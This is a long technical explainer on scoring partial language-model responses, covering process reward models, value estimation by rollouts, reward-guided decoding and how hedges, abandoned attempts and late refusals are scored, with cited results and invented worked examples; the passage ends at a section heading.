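# How to judge a response before it is finished without penalizing necessary detours

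## What it means to score an unfinished response

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many systems score the response before it is finished. Developers use these early scores to train models, choose among unfinished answers, and stop harmful text before a user has read much of it.

Some good responses look bad partway through. A careful answer may open with a statement of doubt, a mathematical solution may pursue a failing idea for a page, and a refusal may come only after two sentences that seemed to go along with the request. A scorer that marks down every such opening also marks down the good answers that needed one.

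### Prefixes, outcome rewards and credit

The terms for this problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives the standard framing. The state is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far, called the *prefix*. The action is the next token, which extends the prefix, and the reward arrives only at the end.

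An *outcome reward* is a score for the finished response. For tasks with checkable answers, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. These rewards are easy to compute when a verifier exists, but they carry very little information. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per response on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, according to Zhang. An outcome reward gives only a single 0 or 1 as feedback on all those tokens.

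Working out which parts of a response contributed to its final score is the *credit-assignment* problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, barely addresses it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and applies the result equally to every token in that response. A wrong idea near the start of a successful solution therefore gets as much credit as the line that solved the problem. Most steps probably deserve neither credit nor blame. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each step of a mathematical solution changed the chance of success and found that most changed it little or not at all.

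A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model that developers train to score each step of a response. In the simplest design, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe it, the PRM takes the prompt x and the steps so far, s₁ to sₜ, and returns a number between 0 and 1:

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

Here f is the raw output of a neural network and σ is a function that maps it into that range. The training labels, not the formula, determine what the number means, and they differ a good deal from one PRM to another.

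*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), the best-known early work, had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. This produced about 800,000 labels. The resulting PRM was better at picking correct solutions than a reward model trained only on final answers, and it chose a correct one on 78.2% of test problems. The paper attributes this advantage to credit assignment, since a step label shows where a solution went wrong. Many later papers replace the human labelers with automatic methods. Math-Shepherd, for example, samples several continuations from a step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

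The human labels describe the text written so far, while Math-Shepherd's labels describe what the model tends to write next. The two will usually agree on a solution with no false starts, but they may differ on one that recovers from a mistake.

### Value, action value and advantage

Three quantities make "what the model tends to write next" exact. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define them for a prefix s, a next step a and a final reward R:

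- Value: V(s) = E[R | s]
- Action value: Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]
- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

E is the average over the ways a given model would continue. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V(s) is the probability that the model answers correctly starting from s. Q(s, a) is that probability after the model has taken step a, which may be a token, a sentence or a paragraph. Adding a given step to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so Q(s, a) equals the value of that longer prefix. The advantage is how much the step changes the value.

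V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all the next steps the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is. The advantages at any prefix therefore average to zero under the same weighting, and a step has a positive advantage only if it is better than the model's average next step there. The value depends on the model as well as the prefix, so a strong model may recover from an opening that a weak one cannot.

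Here, the "value" of a prefix means the average outcome over its possible continuations. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) instead defines it as 1 if any continuation reaches a correct, properly reasoned solution. That standard is far more lenient when the model can take text back, because in principle it can abandon almost any bad start.

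Nobody can compute that average exactly for a real model, so researchers estimate it with *rollouts*. They have the model complete the prefix K separate times and average the K outcome rewards. If the true value is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/K). Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine rollouts per prefix by default in training, and 256 when they needed a reference value for checking other estimates. Du and colleagues used 50. Each rollout requires generating the rest of a response, which is the main reason for training a PRM or another fast scorer to predict the result instead.

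### Detours, and two meanings of "looks bad"

A *detour* is a stretch of a response that looks bad when the model writes it but leads to a good ending. It is necessary if leaving it out would make the ending worse on average. Three kinds come up repeatedly in the research.

A *hedge* is wording that signals the writer's uncertainty about a claim, such as "I'm not entirely sure" before an answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models by putting hedges before otherwise identical answers. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. They were scoring complete answers, so a hedge can lower a response's score even when the response is finished.

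The second kind is a wrong idea that the model later drops. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that long reasoning often corrects earlier steps, and that labels that stop at the first mistake miss the correction. Its rules count a step as correct if it repairs an earlier error and as incorrect if it builds on one.

A *late refusal* begins to engage with a harmful request and then declines. Such a response is hard to score partway through because, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) illustrates, one that opens "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" may go on to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

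In all three cases, "looks bad" can mean either that the text reads badly, because it is hesitant, mistaken or alarming, or that the chance of a good ending has fallen. A reader can judge the first directly from the text, but measuring the second takes rollouts because it depends on what the model will do next.

In one model's solution to a competition geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two sentences that look about equally important but had very different effects. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Measured by rollouts, the first sentence left the model's chance of reaching its correct final answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences read as admissions of trouble, so a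 scorer that looks for confident prose might well mark them down.

### A running example: openings D and T

Suppose a model can open its solution to a mathematics problem in one of two ways. Opening D (direct) applies a formula at once, while opening T (trial) tries a guess that the model will later drop. Someone runs 100 rollouts from each opening and separately asks a judge to score each opening from its text alone. All the numbers are invented.

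| Opening | What it does | Correct endings in 100 rollouts | Judge of the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Applies a formula at once | 60 | 0.9 |
| T | Tries a guess it will later drop | 80 | 0.4 |

T reads worse than D but succeeds more often. If D is what the model writes when it skips the guess, the guess is a necessary detour, because skipping it lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. Even a competent judge can get this wrong, because the guess is a wrong idea and 0.4 may be a fair mark for the text.

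Suppose also that the model picks D and T equally often. The value of the bare prompt is then 0.70, the advantage of D is −0.10, and the advantage of T is +0.10.

A hundred rollouts from each opening are enough to tell the openings apart, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 and the gap is 0.20. With nine each, the standard error would be about 0.21, as large as the gap. Training can tolerate that much noise because it averages over many updates, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that even small numbers of rollouts worked well. The noise doesn't average out in a one-time decision about a single response.

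### What a wrong low score costs

The price of scoring T too low depends on what the score is for.

Training usually raises the probability of steps with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of steps with a negative one. If the judge's scores are used as values, their average is 0.65, so D appears to have an advantage of +0.25 and T an advantage of −0.25, and both signs are wrong. If continued long enough, training on these scores produces a model that always writes D, and its success rate falls from 70% to 60% when it could have risen to 80%. The model also becomes less likely to write openings like T on other problems.

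During generation, a search method can use early scores to choose among continuations. Beam search, for example, extends several prefixes by one step, scores the results, keeps the few with the highest scores and discards the rest. If it keeps only one and uses the judge, it keeps D, and the chance of success on this problem is 60% instead of 80%. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) points out that a wrongly high score wastes some computation on a poor branch, whereas a wrongly low one can permanently remove a promising branch. Keeping more prefixes at each step makes losing a promising branch less likely but takes more computation.

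The early scores in such a search also tend to be the least reliable. Cinquin and colleagues tested one PRM with its matching model on 23 mathematics benchmarks. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search with this PRM did not significantly beat writing eight full solutions and picking the one with the best score, and it took more computation. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues was also used to rank complete solutions. Its success therefore supports scoring steps but provides little evidence about acting on those scores before a solution is finished.

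The last use is stopping harmful output. In streaming moderation, a filter checks a response for harm while the user is already reading it. Lenin and colleagues identify two errors that arise only in this setting: stopping a response that would have stayed safe, and stopping only after the user has seen something unsafe. Waiting for more evidence makes the first error less common and the second more common. When a filter stops a safe response, the user's loss depends on what the response was about to say. The user loses little if it was about to refuse, but a nurse who asked for a drug's overdose threshold loses the whole answer. Nothing replaces that answer, whereas a search that drops T still has D.

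Good filters still make some errors of this sort. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to predict the harm in likely continuations, and its largest version wrongly flagged 4.5% of the benign responses in one test. That test uses harmless answers that share much of their wording with unsafe requests, so the rate on ordinary conversations should be lower.

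### Five views

Researchers disagree about what an early score should measure and about when anyone should act on it. Their positions fall into five groups.

- **Likely endings.** A prefix should get the average result of its likely continuations, which is how Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define the true value of a partial response.
- **Correctness so far.** A prefix should get a high score only if everything in it is right, on the principle, which *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) adopts for reasoning without backtracking, that a single wrong step spoils the chain.
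- **Progress.** Each step should get the change it brings about, whether in some chosen function of the state, as in potential-based shaping, or in the chance of success, as with the advantages that *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves can serve as an optimal process reward.
- **Waiting.** Only the finished response should get a score, a position that fits the experience of *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), which reports trying many designs for process rewards and finding none effective.
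- **Reversibility.** Early scores should drive only decisions that the system can undo, as in the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, which sometimes erases what the model has written and tries again.

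## Score a prefix by how its likely continuations turn out

An opening's value measures how likely it is to end well. A search method needs this information to choose between two openings, and a training method needs it to decide which one to encourage. In the running example, T has a value of 0.80 and D has a value of 0.60. T's guess is wrong when the model writes it, but that does not count against T.

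### Guiding each token with an exact value

Suppose a developer has a base model and wants responses that resemble its own but earn higher rewards. A common way to state this goal is to give each complete response y to a prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · τ(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the base model's probability of writing y, ∝ means "proportional to", and τ is a nonnegative weight that grows with the reward. Researchers call π* the reward-tilted distribution. If τ is a 0/1 outcome reward, tilting removes the incorrect responses and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. If the reward r is graded, the usual weight is exp(r/β), and a smaller β favors high rewards more strongly.

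Let V(s) be the average weight τ over the base model's continuations of prefix s. For a 0/1 reward, this is the value defined earlier. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, if V is known exactly, we can sample from the tilted distribution by choosing each next token a with probability proportional to π(a | s) · V(s, a), where V(s, a) is the value of the prefix after adding a. We therefore don't need to list and reweight every possible response, which would be infeasible.

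The proof is short. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so the weights π(a | s) · V(s, a) add up to V(s). The sampler therefore chooses a with probability π(a | s) · V(s, a) / V(s). To get the probability of a whole response, multiply these terms together. Each intermediate value appears once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel, which leaves

π(y | x) · τ(x, y) / V(x)

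V(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so this is the tilted distribution.

In the running example, the base model picks D and T equally often. The value-guided sampler picks T with probability 0.80 / (0.60 + 0.80), or about 57%. Of the 200 rollouts, 140 end correctly, and 80 of those (also 57%) open with T. The sampler therefore takes a detour as often as the model's own successful responses do. If it used the scores from the judge who sees only the text, it would pick T 31% of the time.

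Using a prefix's exact value can also save a great deal of computation. In a toy task from Rohatgi and colleagues, each token is a, b or c with equal probability, and a response succeeds if it contains no c. With 20 tokens, about one response in 3,300 succeeds, so writing complete responses until one succeeds takes around 66,000 tokens. Any prefix that contains a c has a value of zero, so a sampler that uses exact values can discard each c as it appears and finish in about 30 tokens. Real scorers only approximate the value, and their small errors can grow over a long response if the sampler never backtracks.

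An earlier method, from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), multiplies each token's base probability by exp(λV), where V is the mean reward and λ sets the strength. This rule treats each token as a separate problem, maximizing the expected gain in value minus a penalty for departing from the base model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that multiplying such token-level targets together generally does not give the tilted distribution over whole responses. With λ = 5, the rule picks T about 73% of the time, whereas tilting whole responses by exp(5r) gives 57%.

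### Why a repaired error costs little

A prefix's value may rise or fall as the model writes, but its expected change is always zero because advantages average to zero. This makes the sequence of values a martingale. *BRIAR* (2026) derives this property for models that write out their reasoning, and *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) for models that control robots.

Value therefore already allows for whatever the model usually does next, including its repairs. Take a prefix with a value of 0.80, and suppose the model then makes an algebra error. In nine continuations out of ten it catches the error and returns to a position as good as the one it left. In the tenth it never notices, and the answer is wrong. The value just after the error is

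0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72

The error lowers the prefix's value by 0.08. A rule that gave zero to any prefix containing a mistake would lower it by 0.80, ten times as much. If the model later repairs the error, the value rises by 0.08, and if it never does, the value falls by 0.72. These two changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

This method therefore penalizes the error only for the risk that the model will not recover from it. It does not penalize a necessary detour such as T, because T's advantage is positive.

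The amount that value can move is also limited. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* states that, from a prefix with success probability P, the squares of all later changes add up on average to P(1 − P), which is never more than 0.25. For the bare prompt in the running example, this average is 0.21, of which the choice between D and T contributes 0.01. If a scorer's output routinely drops by 0.4 at a hedge and recovers a sentence later, each drop and recovery adds 0.32 to the sum, so the scorer cannot be tracking the chance of success.

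This suggests a test for a trained scorer. Over many responses from the model, the final score minus an earlier score should average zero, and the difference should not correlate with the earlier score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) checks both on a reward model trained to score prefixes coherently. It also tracks the score within individual answers. When the question is "What is the capital of Italy?" and the answer is "It is Rome", the score falls at "It is" and rises sharply at "Rome". One such answer doesn't prove the scorer wrong, because the test concerns averages over many responses. But if the model almost always continues "It is" with "Rome", the sharp rise means that the scorer rated "It is" too low.

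The property requires a fixed model, and the value also depends on how many tokens the model has left. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* includes this limit in its definition. The same detour can lower the value only slightly early in a response but much more near the token limit, where a repair may no longer fit.

### How developers train a prefix scorer

The direct method is to run several rollouts from each prefix and train a scorer on the results. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, which estimates the prefix's value. A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds. With nine rollouts, a prefix whose true value is 0.10 gets a hard label of 1 about 61% of the time, and D and T would both get one almost every time.

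Soft labels keep the difference between D and T but are noisy when there are few rollouts. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that standard training treats the observed share as the true probability, so the scorer may learn the noise. It recommends treating the label as a count, such as 6 successes in 9 trials.

Regression on final rewards is cheaper. The base model writes one complete response, a reward model or verifier scores it, and every prefix of the response gets that final reward as its target. The scorer then minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the target:

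½ · Σₜ (V_θ(sₜ) − r)²

Here V_θ is the scorer, sₜ is the prefix after t tokens and r is the final reward. A single target may be badly off, as when a response that opens with T fails and gives T a target of 0. But the average of the targets minimizes squared error, so after many responses the scorer's output for T approaches 0.80. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the exact values.

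Their own method, CD-Q, uses a bootstrapped update, in which the scorer's current predictions supply its next targets. For an unfinished prefix, the target is the average of the scorer's predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For a finished response, the target is the actual reward. If the scorer gives D 0.60 and T 0.80, the target for the bare prompt is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70. As training continues, the rewards for finished responses influence predictions for earlier and earlier prefixes. The responses need not come from the base model, but the update requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

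These experiments are now dated and used small models from Google's PaLM 2 family. When the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than those from regression. Choosing the best of 6 candidate blocks at a time with CD-Q did about as well as choosing the best of 50 full responses. The scorers were weaker on helpfulness and harmlessness, picking the preferred reply in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Neither method did as well there as choosing among full responses.

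### Using a full-response reward model on prefixes

Many systems skip this training and apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Developers usually train such a model with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of complete responses, one of which is preferred. The formula sets the probability that response 1 is preferred to response 2 to σ(r₁ − r₂). Here r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the two responses, and σ again maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

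*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give prefixes arbitrary scores, because the training loss contains only the scores of complete responses. For example, a model could fit the data perfectly by giving zero to every prefix and the right score to every complete response. A search that used this model would get no guidance until the last token. Another model that fits the data perfectly could give D a high score and T a low one.

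The theorem covers what training permits, but a real network might still apply some of what it learned to unfinished replies. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much, using pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public human-preference dataset, with both replies cut to the same length. Existing reward models scored the beginning of the preferred reply higher in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. Even an exact value would fall well short of 100%, since five tokens seldom settle which reply will be better, but 60% at 50 tokens is still weak guidance.

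Rashid and colleagues responded in 2024 by also training on prefixes, giving each prefix the label of its finished response. If response 1 beats response 2, the first ten tokens of response 1 count as beating the first ten tokens of response 2. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that this method can rank the opening of the best response below another opening.

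A small dataset shows how. Suppose it holds three comparisons among four responses to one prompt:

| Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Excellent, opens with T | Fair, opens with D |
| Fair, opens with D | Poor, opens with T |
| Fair, opens with D | Poor in another way, opens with T |

When these labels are applied to the openings, T beats D in one comparison out of three. With enough training, the scores satisfy σ(S(T) − S(D)) = 1/3, where S is the score of an opening, so T scores about 0.69 below D. The only excellent response opens with T, so a search that keeps the higher-scoring opening can't reach it.

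The trouble comes from the mix of responses in the dataset. Suppose instead that each comparison pairs a random response that the model in the running example writes from T with one it writes from D. T's response is right and D's wrong in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of pairs, and the reverse holds in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. T wins about 73% of the pairs that have a winner, so the inherited labels rank it first. Regression on final rewards also passes the final result back to every prefix, and it is sound for the same reason, because the responses come from the model whose value the scorer is meant to learn. But preference datasets usually hold only one or a few responses for each opening, and other models may have written them.

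The 2025 paper also criticizes scoring a prefix by its exact value. In its example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The first opening has a mean reward of 0, so it again ranks lower even though it begins the best response. The paper proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible continuation instead.

Which score is right depends on how the response will be finished. The safe opening, worth 4, is better if the base model will continue on its own, but the risky one is better if a search can find its continuation worth 6. The exponential weight from the start of this section also favors the risky opening when β is small enough. With β = 1, the average of exp(r) is about 202 for the risky opening and 55 for the safe one. So this example is evidence against using the mean reward, but not against values in general. Scoring by the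 best continuation has its own weakness on problems with 0/1 rewards, where D and T would both get 1.

### Better places to score, and better agreement with the ending

One response to the 2024 theorem is to keep the ordinary reward model and change when it scores. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores a response only where a unit of meaning is complete. It locates these points using the base model's uncertainty about the next token, which tends to be low within a phrase and to jump at the start of a new one. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, or the segment reaches a length limit such as 32 tokens, the reward model scores the prefix. The system then keeps the new segment or discards it and samples another.

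Reward models were more accurate at these points than at fixed intervals, and their scores correlated more strongly with the score of the finished response. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the method took 76 minutes to write 100 responses, while writing 20 full responses to each prompt and keeping the best took 235 minutes. GPT-4 judged the method's responses at least as good as the base model's in 99% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of a model trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, in 64%.

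Scoring at complete phrases prevents unfair penalties for half-finished sentences, but a detour is usually longer than that. The guess in opening T may fill several complete sentences before the model drops it, and the reward model would score each of them. The method is also strict early on, setting its first acceptance threshold slightly above the reward model's score for the prompt alone, on the grounds that early segments matter most.

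Xie and colleagues retrained the scorer. Their method, SP-PRM, aims for what they call score consistency, which requires that if one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. A search guided by a scorer with this property would always find the response that the scorer rates highest.

Taken literally, the condition is too strong for responses with detours. Suppose opening T sometimes leads to the best response and sometimes to the worst, while opening D leads to one in between. T must score at least as high as D because T's best response beats D's, and D must score at least as high as T because D's response beats T's worst. The two scores must be equal, even if T succeeds far more often. The condition allows two openings to have different scores only when every response from one beats every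 response from the other.

In practice, SP-PRM only trains toward this condition. It cuts preference pairs at random points, gives the prefixes the same labels as the full responses, and then filters them with a second reward model trained on full responses. SP-PRM drops a pair if the second model ranks the prefixes in the opposite order, and gives more weight to pairs on which that model is more confident. The filter turned out to be important. Without it, the scorer guided a model toward a scrambled egg recipe that included the repeated text "Stir stir stir."

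SP-PRM produced moderate gains. On grade-school math problems, it raised the accuracy of a search over short chunks of text from 57.5% to 61.0% with a 1-billion-parameter model and from 65.5% to 68.0% with a 3-billion-parameter one. It also slightly improved Cascade Reward Sampling on dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter model, raising the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the base model's from 65.7% to 67.3%. After training, the scorers' rankings of 50-token prefixes matched the final preference in up to about 65% of pairs.

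The filter probably removes pairs from which a scorer could learn that a bad-looking opening can end well. When the better response opens with a detour, the second reward model is likely to score the other opening higher, and the pair is then dropped from the training data. Xie and colleagues also used large language models, in place of people, to compare the prefixes directly. At 5 tokens, the models' choices matched the final preference in fewer than 45% of pairs, so how an opening read was no guide to how the full responses would compare.

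### A recent value model for robots and cars

Value prediction is now used on models that reason before they act. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a value model called TRUST for systems that take in camera images, write a short piece of reasoning and then drive a simulated car or move a robot arm. TRUST predicts from the images and the reasoning so far whether the finished reasoning will be correct. As in regression on final rewards, an AI judge labels each finished text the system writes, and every position in the text gets that label. The driving version was trained on 49,303 of these texts.

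TRUST's flags agreed with the judge on 88.9% of 730 held-out driving texts. A monitor that never raised a flag would have scored 75.9%, because that share of the texts was correct. The judge accepted about 27% of the texts that TRUST flagged.

When the predicted chance of correctness falls below a threshold, TRUST also steers the text by raising the probability of whichever of the ten most likely next tokens lead to higher predicted values. This increased the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. Writing four complete texts and keeping the one with the best final TRUST score took about as long and reached 85.9%. Steering corrected 76.1% of the incorrect texts, compared with 46.0% for choosing among four, but it also made 5.6% of the correct texts incorrect, compared with 1.4%. In the 300 hardest driving scenes, steering cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%.

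With the robot arm, steering greatly improved what the system wrote about its grip and next action, but the task success rate barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. A value model predicts whatever outcome its labels record. Here the labels recorded whether the reasoning was correct, and the robot's movements did not reliably follow its reasoning.

TRUST is good evidence that a scorer can learn to predict endings from prefixes. It is weaker evidence about detours, because the driving texts it quotes are single sentences with little room to go wrong and recover.

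### The value depends on who finishes the response

The main objection to value is that it belongs to a prefix and a completer together, the completer being the model that writes the rollouts. Suppose a developer saves money by running the rollouts for the running example with a smaller model:

| Opening | Correct endings with the original model | Correct endings with the weaker completer |
|---|---|---|
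| D | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| T | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The ranking flips because the weaker model can apply a formula nearly as well as the original one but seldom detects that the guess in T is wrong. Each column accurately measures the model that produced it. But if the developer uses the second column to guide the original model, a search that keeps one opening will keep D, the same mistake it makes with the judge that scores only the text. A value-guided sampler would write T 29% of the time instead of 57%.

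*SCAN* (2025) points out that PRMs trained on rollouts estimate the completer's potential to reach the right answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that rollout estimates can be too pessimistic and lead a search to discard paths that would have worked.

Detours are especially prone to this problem because finishing them well takes an extra skill. In the earlier example, the model repairs its error nine times in ten. If a completer repairs the error with probability q and otherwise fails, the value after the error is 0.80q. That is 0.72 for the original model, 0.40 for a completer that repairs it half the time and 0.08 for one that repairs it one time in ten. The penalty for the same text, measured as the drop from 0.80, therefore ranges from 0.08 to 0.72 depending on the completer.

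Some evidence suggests that a scorer trained with one model can guide another. Mudgal and colleagues trained scorers with one PaLM 2 model and used them, without retraining, to guide two others, and the results still matched choosing the best of several full responses. But the rewards in those tests were length and a combined measure of helpfulness and harmlessness. Neither depends much on whether a model can find its own mistakes, so the tests don't show whether a scorer's judgments about detours would also hold for a different model.

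The obvious remedy is to run the rollouts with the model that will finish the response, under the same token limit. Some researchers deliberately use a different model to measure progress, but for predicting how this response will end, a mismatch is an error. Even a scorer that starts out accurate can go out of date, because training changes the model and steering changes which prefixes it writes. Karnik and colleagues acknowledge this about TRUST, which learned from unsteered reasoning, and suggest collecting new data as steering changes what the system writes. If the model gets better at recovering from mistakes, an old scorer will tend to penalize detours too heavily.

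## Score a prefix by whether what it says so far is right

Under another view, the scorer judges only whether the text already written is true and follows from what came before, so the score should not depend on which model finishes the response. In the running example, D gets a high score because its formula is valid, and T gets a low one because its guess is wrong.

One argument for this view is that a correct answer can hide bad reasoning. *Beyond the First Error* reproduces a model's solution to a geometry problem in which a point C lies on a 120° arc between A and B. The solution gives the angle ACB as 60°, when it is 120°. It later computes the triangle's area from coordinates and gets the right answer, so an outcome reward credits the false claim along with everything else.

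A second argument is that rollout labels depend on the completer. *Beyond the First Error* labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions with two completers, one built on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions grew longer. In an example from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a model correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. A PRM trained on plain rollout labels scored this step 40 out of 100, while two PRMs trained on cleaned labels scored it about 90. The paper attributes the low score to rollouts that went wrong after this step.

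A person can also check that conversion in seconds, without any rollouts. *Beyond the First Error* had people with university degrees review step labels written by three AI models from 2024, counting a label as accurate only if both the mark and the stated reason were correct. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached 96.3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 72.6% and GPT-4o 66.8%. An AI judge can therefore replace the human labelers, but only if it reasons well enough.

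### Labels that stop at the first error

The labelers for Lightman and colleagues (2023) stopped at the first wrong step, so they didn't have to decide whether step 6 is right when it correctly doubles a wrong number from step 5. Stopping early also saves labor.

Developers usually train a PRM on such data using every step of the correct solutions but only the steps up to the first error in the incorrect ones. The training data therefore contains no labelled examples of a model recovering from a mistake. Some developers fill in the missing labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, for instance, marks every step from the first error onward as incorrect when it trains a comparison model on the 2023 data. Both practices treat a prefix that contains an error as wrong from then on.

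That was a reasonable assumption for short solutions by models that rarely noticed their own mistakes. It also shapes ProcessBench, a widely used test in which a PRM must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracies on flawed and sound solutions. A high score shows that a PRM can find mistakes, but not how it scores the steps after them.

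### Two scorers that make errors permanent

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* writes the assumption down as a definition. Let y(sₜ) be 1 if the prefix after t steps contains a logical error and 0 if it does not. Adding text can't remove an error from the record, so

y(sₜ₊₁) ≥ y(sₜ)

and the label of the whole solution is the largest label of any of its prefixes. Once T's guess leads to a false conclusion, every later prefix has the label 1, including the 80 in 100 that end correctly.

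Trying a value does not have to count as an error right away. The paper calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow, and "let me try 12" contains no conclusion. The annotators for *Beyond the First Error* used a broader definition that includes heading in a wrong direction, so T's guess would probably count as an error from the start.

The 2026 method learns these labels without anyone marking steps. The PRM predicts an error probability pₜ for each prefix, and the training combines the predictions into one for the whole solution:

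p = Σₜ wₜ · pₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

The weights favor the prefixes most likely to contain an error, and do so more strongly when α is smaller. Training then compares p with whether the final answer was wrong. Using only the largest pₜ worked badly, because the PRM learned to predict almost no error until the last step, where the answer is visible. With the weighted sum, a 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative trained on the same kind of data.

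These labels do not fully match the definition. A solution that makes a mistake, repairs it and ends correctly is labeled "no error", which under the definition would mean that every prefix of it is right. The paper treats correct answers with flawed reasoning as noise and tests the effect of that noise. Replacing 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct" lowered the average F1 score only from 64.3 to 62.0. But if the data were full of repaired mistakes, a PRM trained on these labels would learn to overlook such mistakes, and its scores would move closer to value.

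Conditional Reward Modeling, a method from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, builds permanence into the score itself. It defines a "wrong state" as one from which the reasoning can no longer reach the correct answer. The model predicts h(t), the probability that step t enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. The probability of still being on track after t steps is

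S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), the change in log S. Since h(t) is a probability, S can never rise and no step can earn a positive reward.

Suppose the model assigns h values of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05 to three steps, and the third step repairs a mistake in the second. S falls from 0.95 to 0.38 to 0.36. Even a repair that would restore the prefix's value can't raise S. At best, with h = 0, it would leave S at 0.38.

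The method's definition does not count a mistake as a wrong state if the model can still repair it. The PRM has to learn this from data, but its training set, Math-Shepherd, consists of older solutions with far fewer and shorter steps than those of reasoning models, so it probably contains few repairs. If the PRM gives a high h to a mistake that a newer model would fix, the formula has no way to reverse that judgment.

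The method still worked well in training. Zhang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning without checking final answers, and the model solved 43.3% of the problems on AIME 2024. Training with an ordinary PRM gave 10.0%, and training only on checked answers gave 30.0%. Reflective phrases such as "let's check" also became more common as accuracy rose, which is some evidence that a permanent penalty doesn't stop models from reviewing their work. But the formula barely penalizes a review if the PRM detects no error in it, and counting phrases doesn't show how often the model repaired a mistake.

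*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes a way to stop penalizing a response for errors the model has withdrawn. It represents the reasoning as a graph of premises and conclusions, with an arrow from each statement to whatever the model derives from it. Ordinary steps add nodes, and backtracking steps delete the conclusions the model has withdrawn. The PRM then scores only what remains, rewritten as a solution without backtracking. If the estimated error probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7 when T's guess enters the graph and falls back to 0.1 when the model drops it, the step that drops the guess counts as an improvement.

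The paper proposes this as a concept but does not test it. Applying it would require deciding which claims the model has withdrawn, which can be hard. In the geometry solution, the model first writes that the angle is 60°, then that it is not necessarily 60°, and then that it is 60° after all. The graph also can't help a search that discards T before the model withdraws the guess.

### Labelling the steps after a mistake

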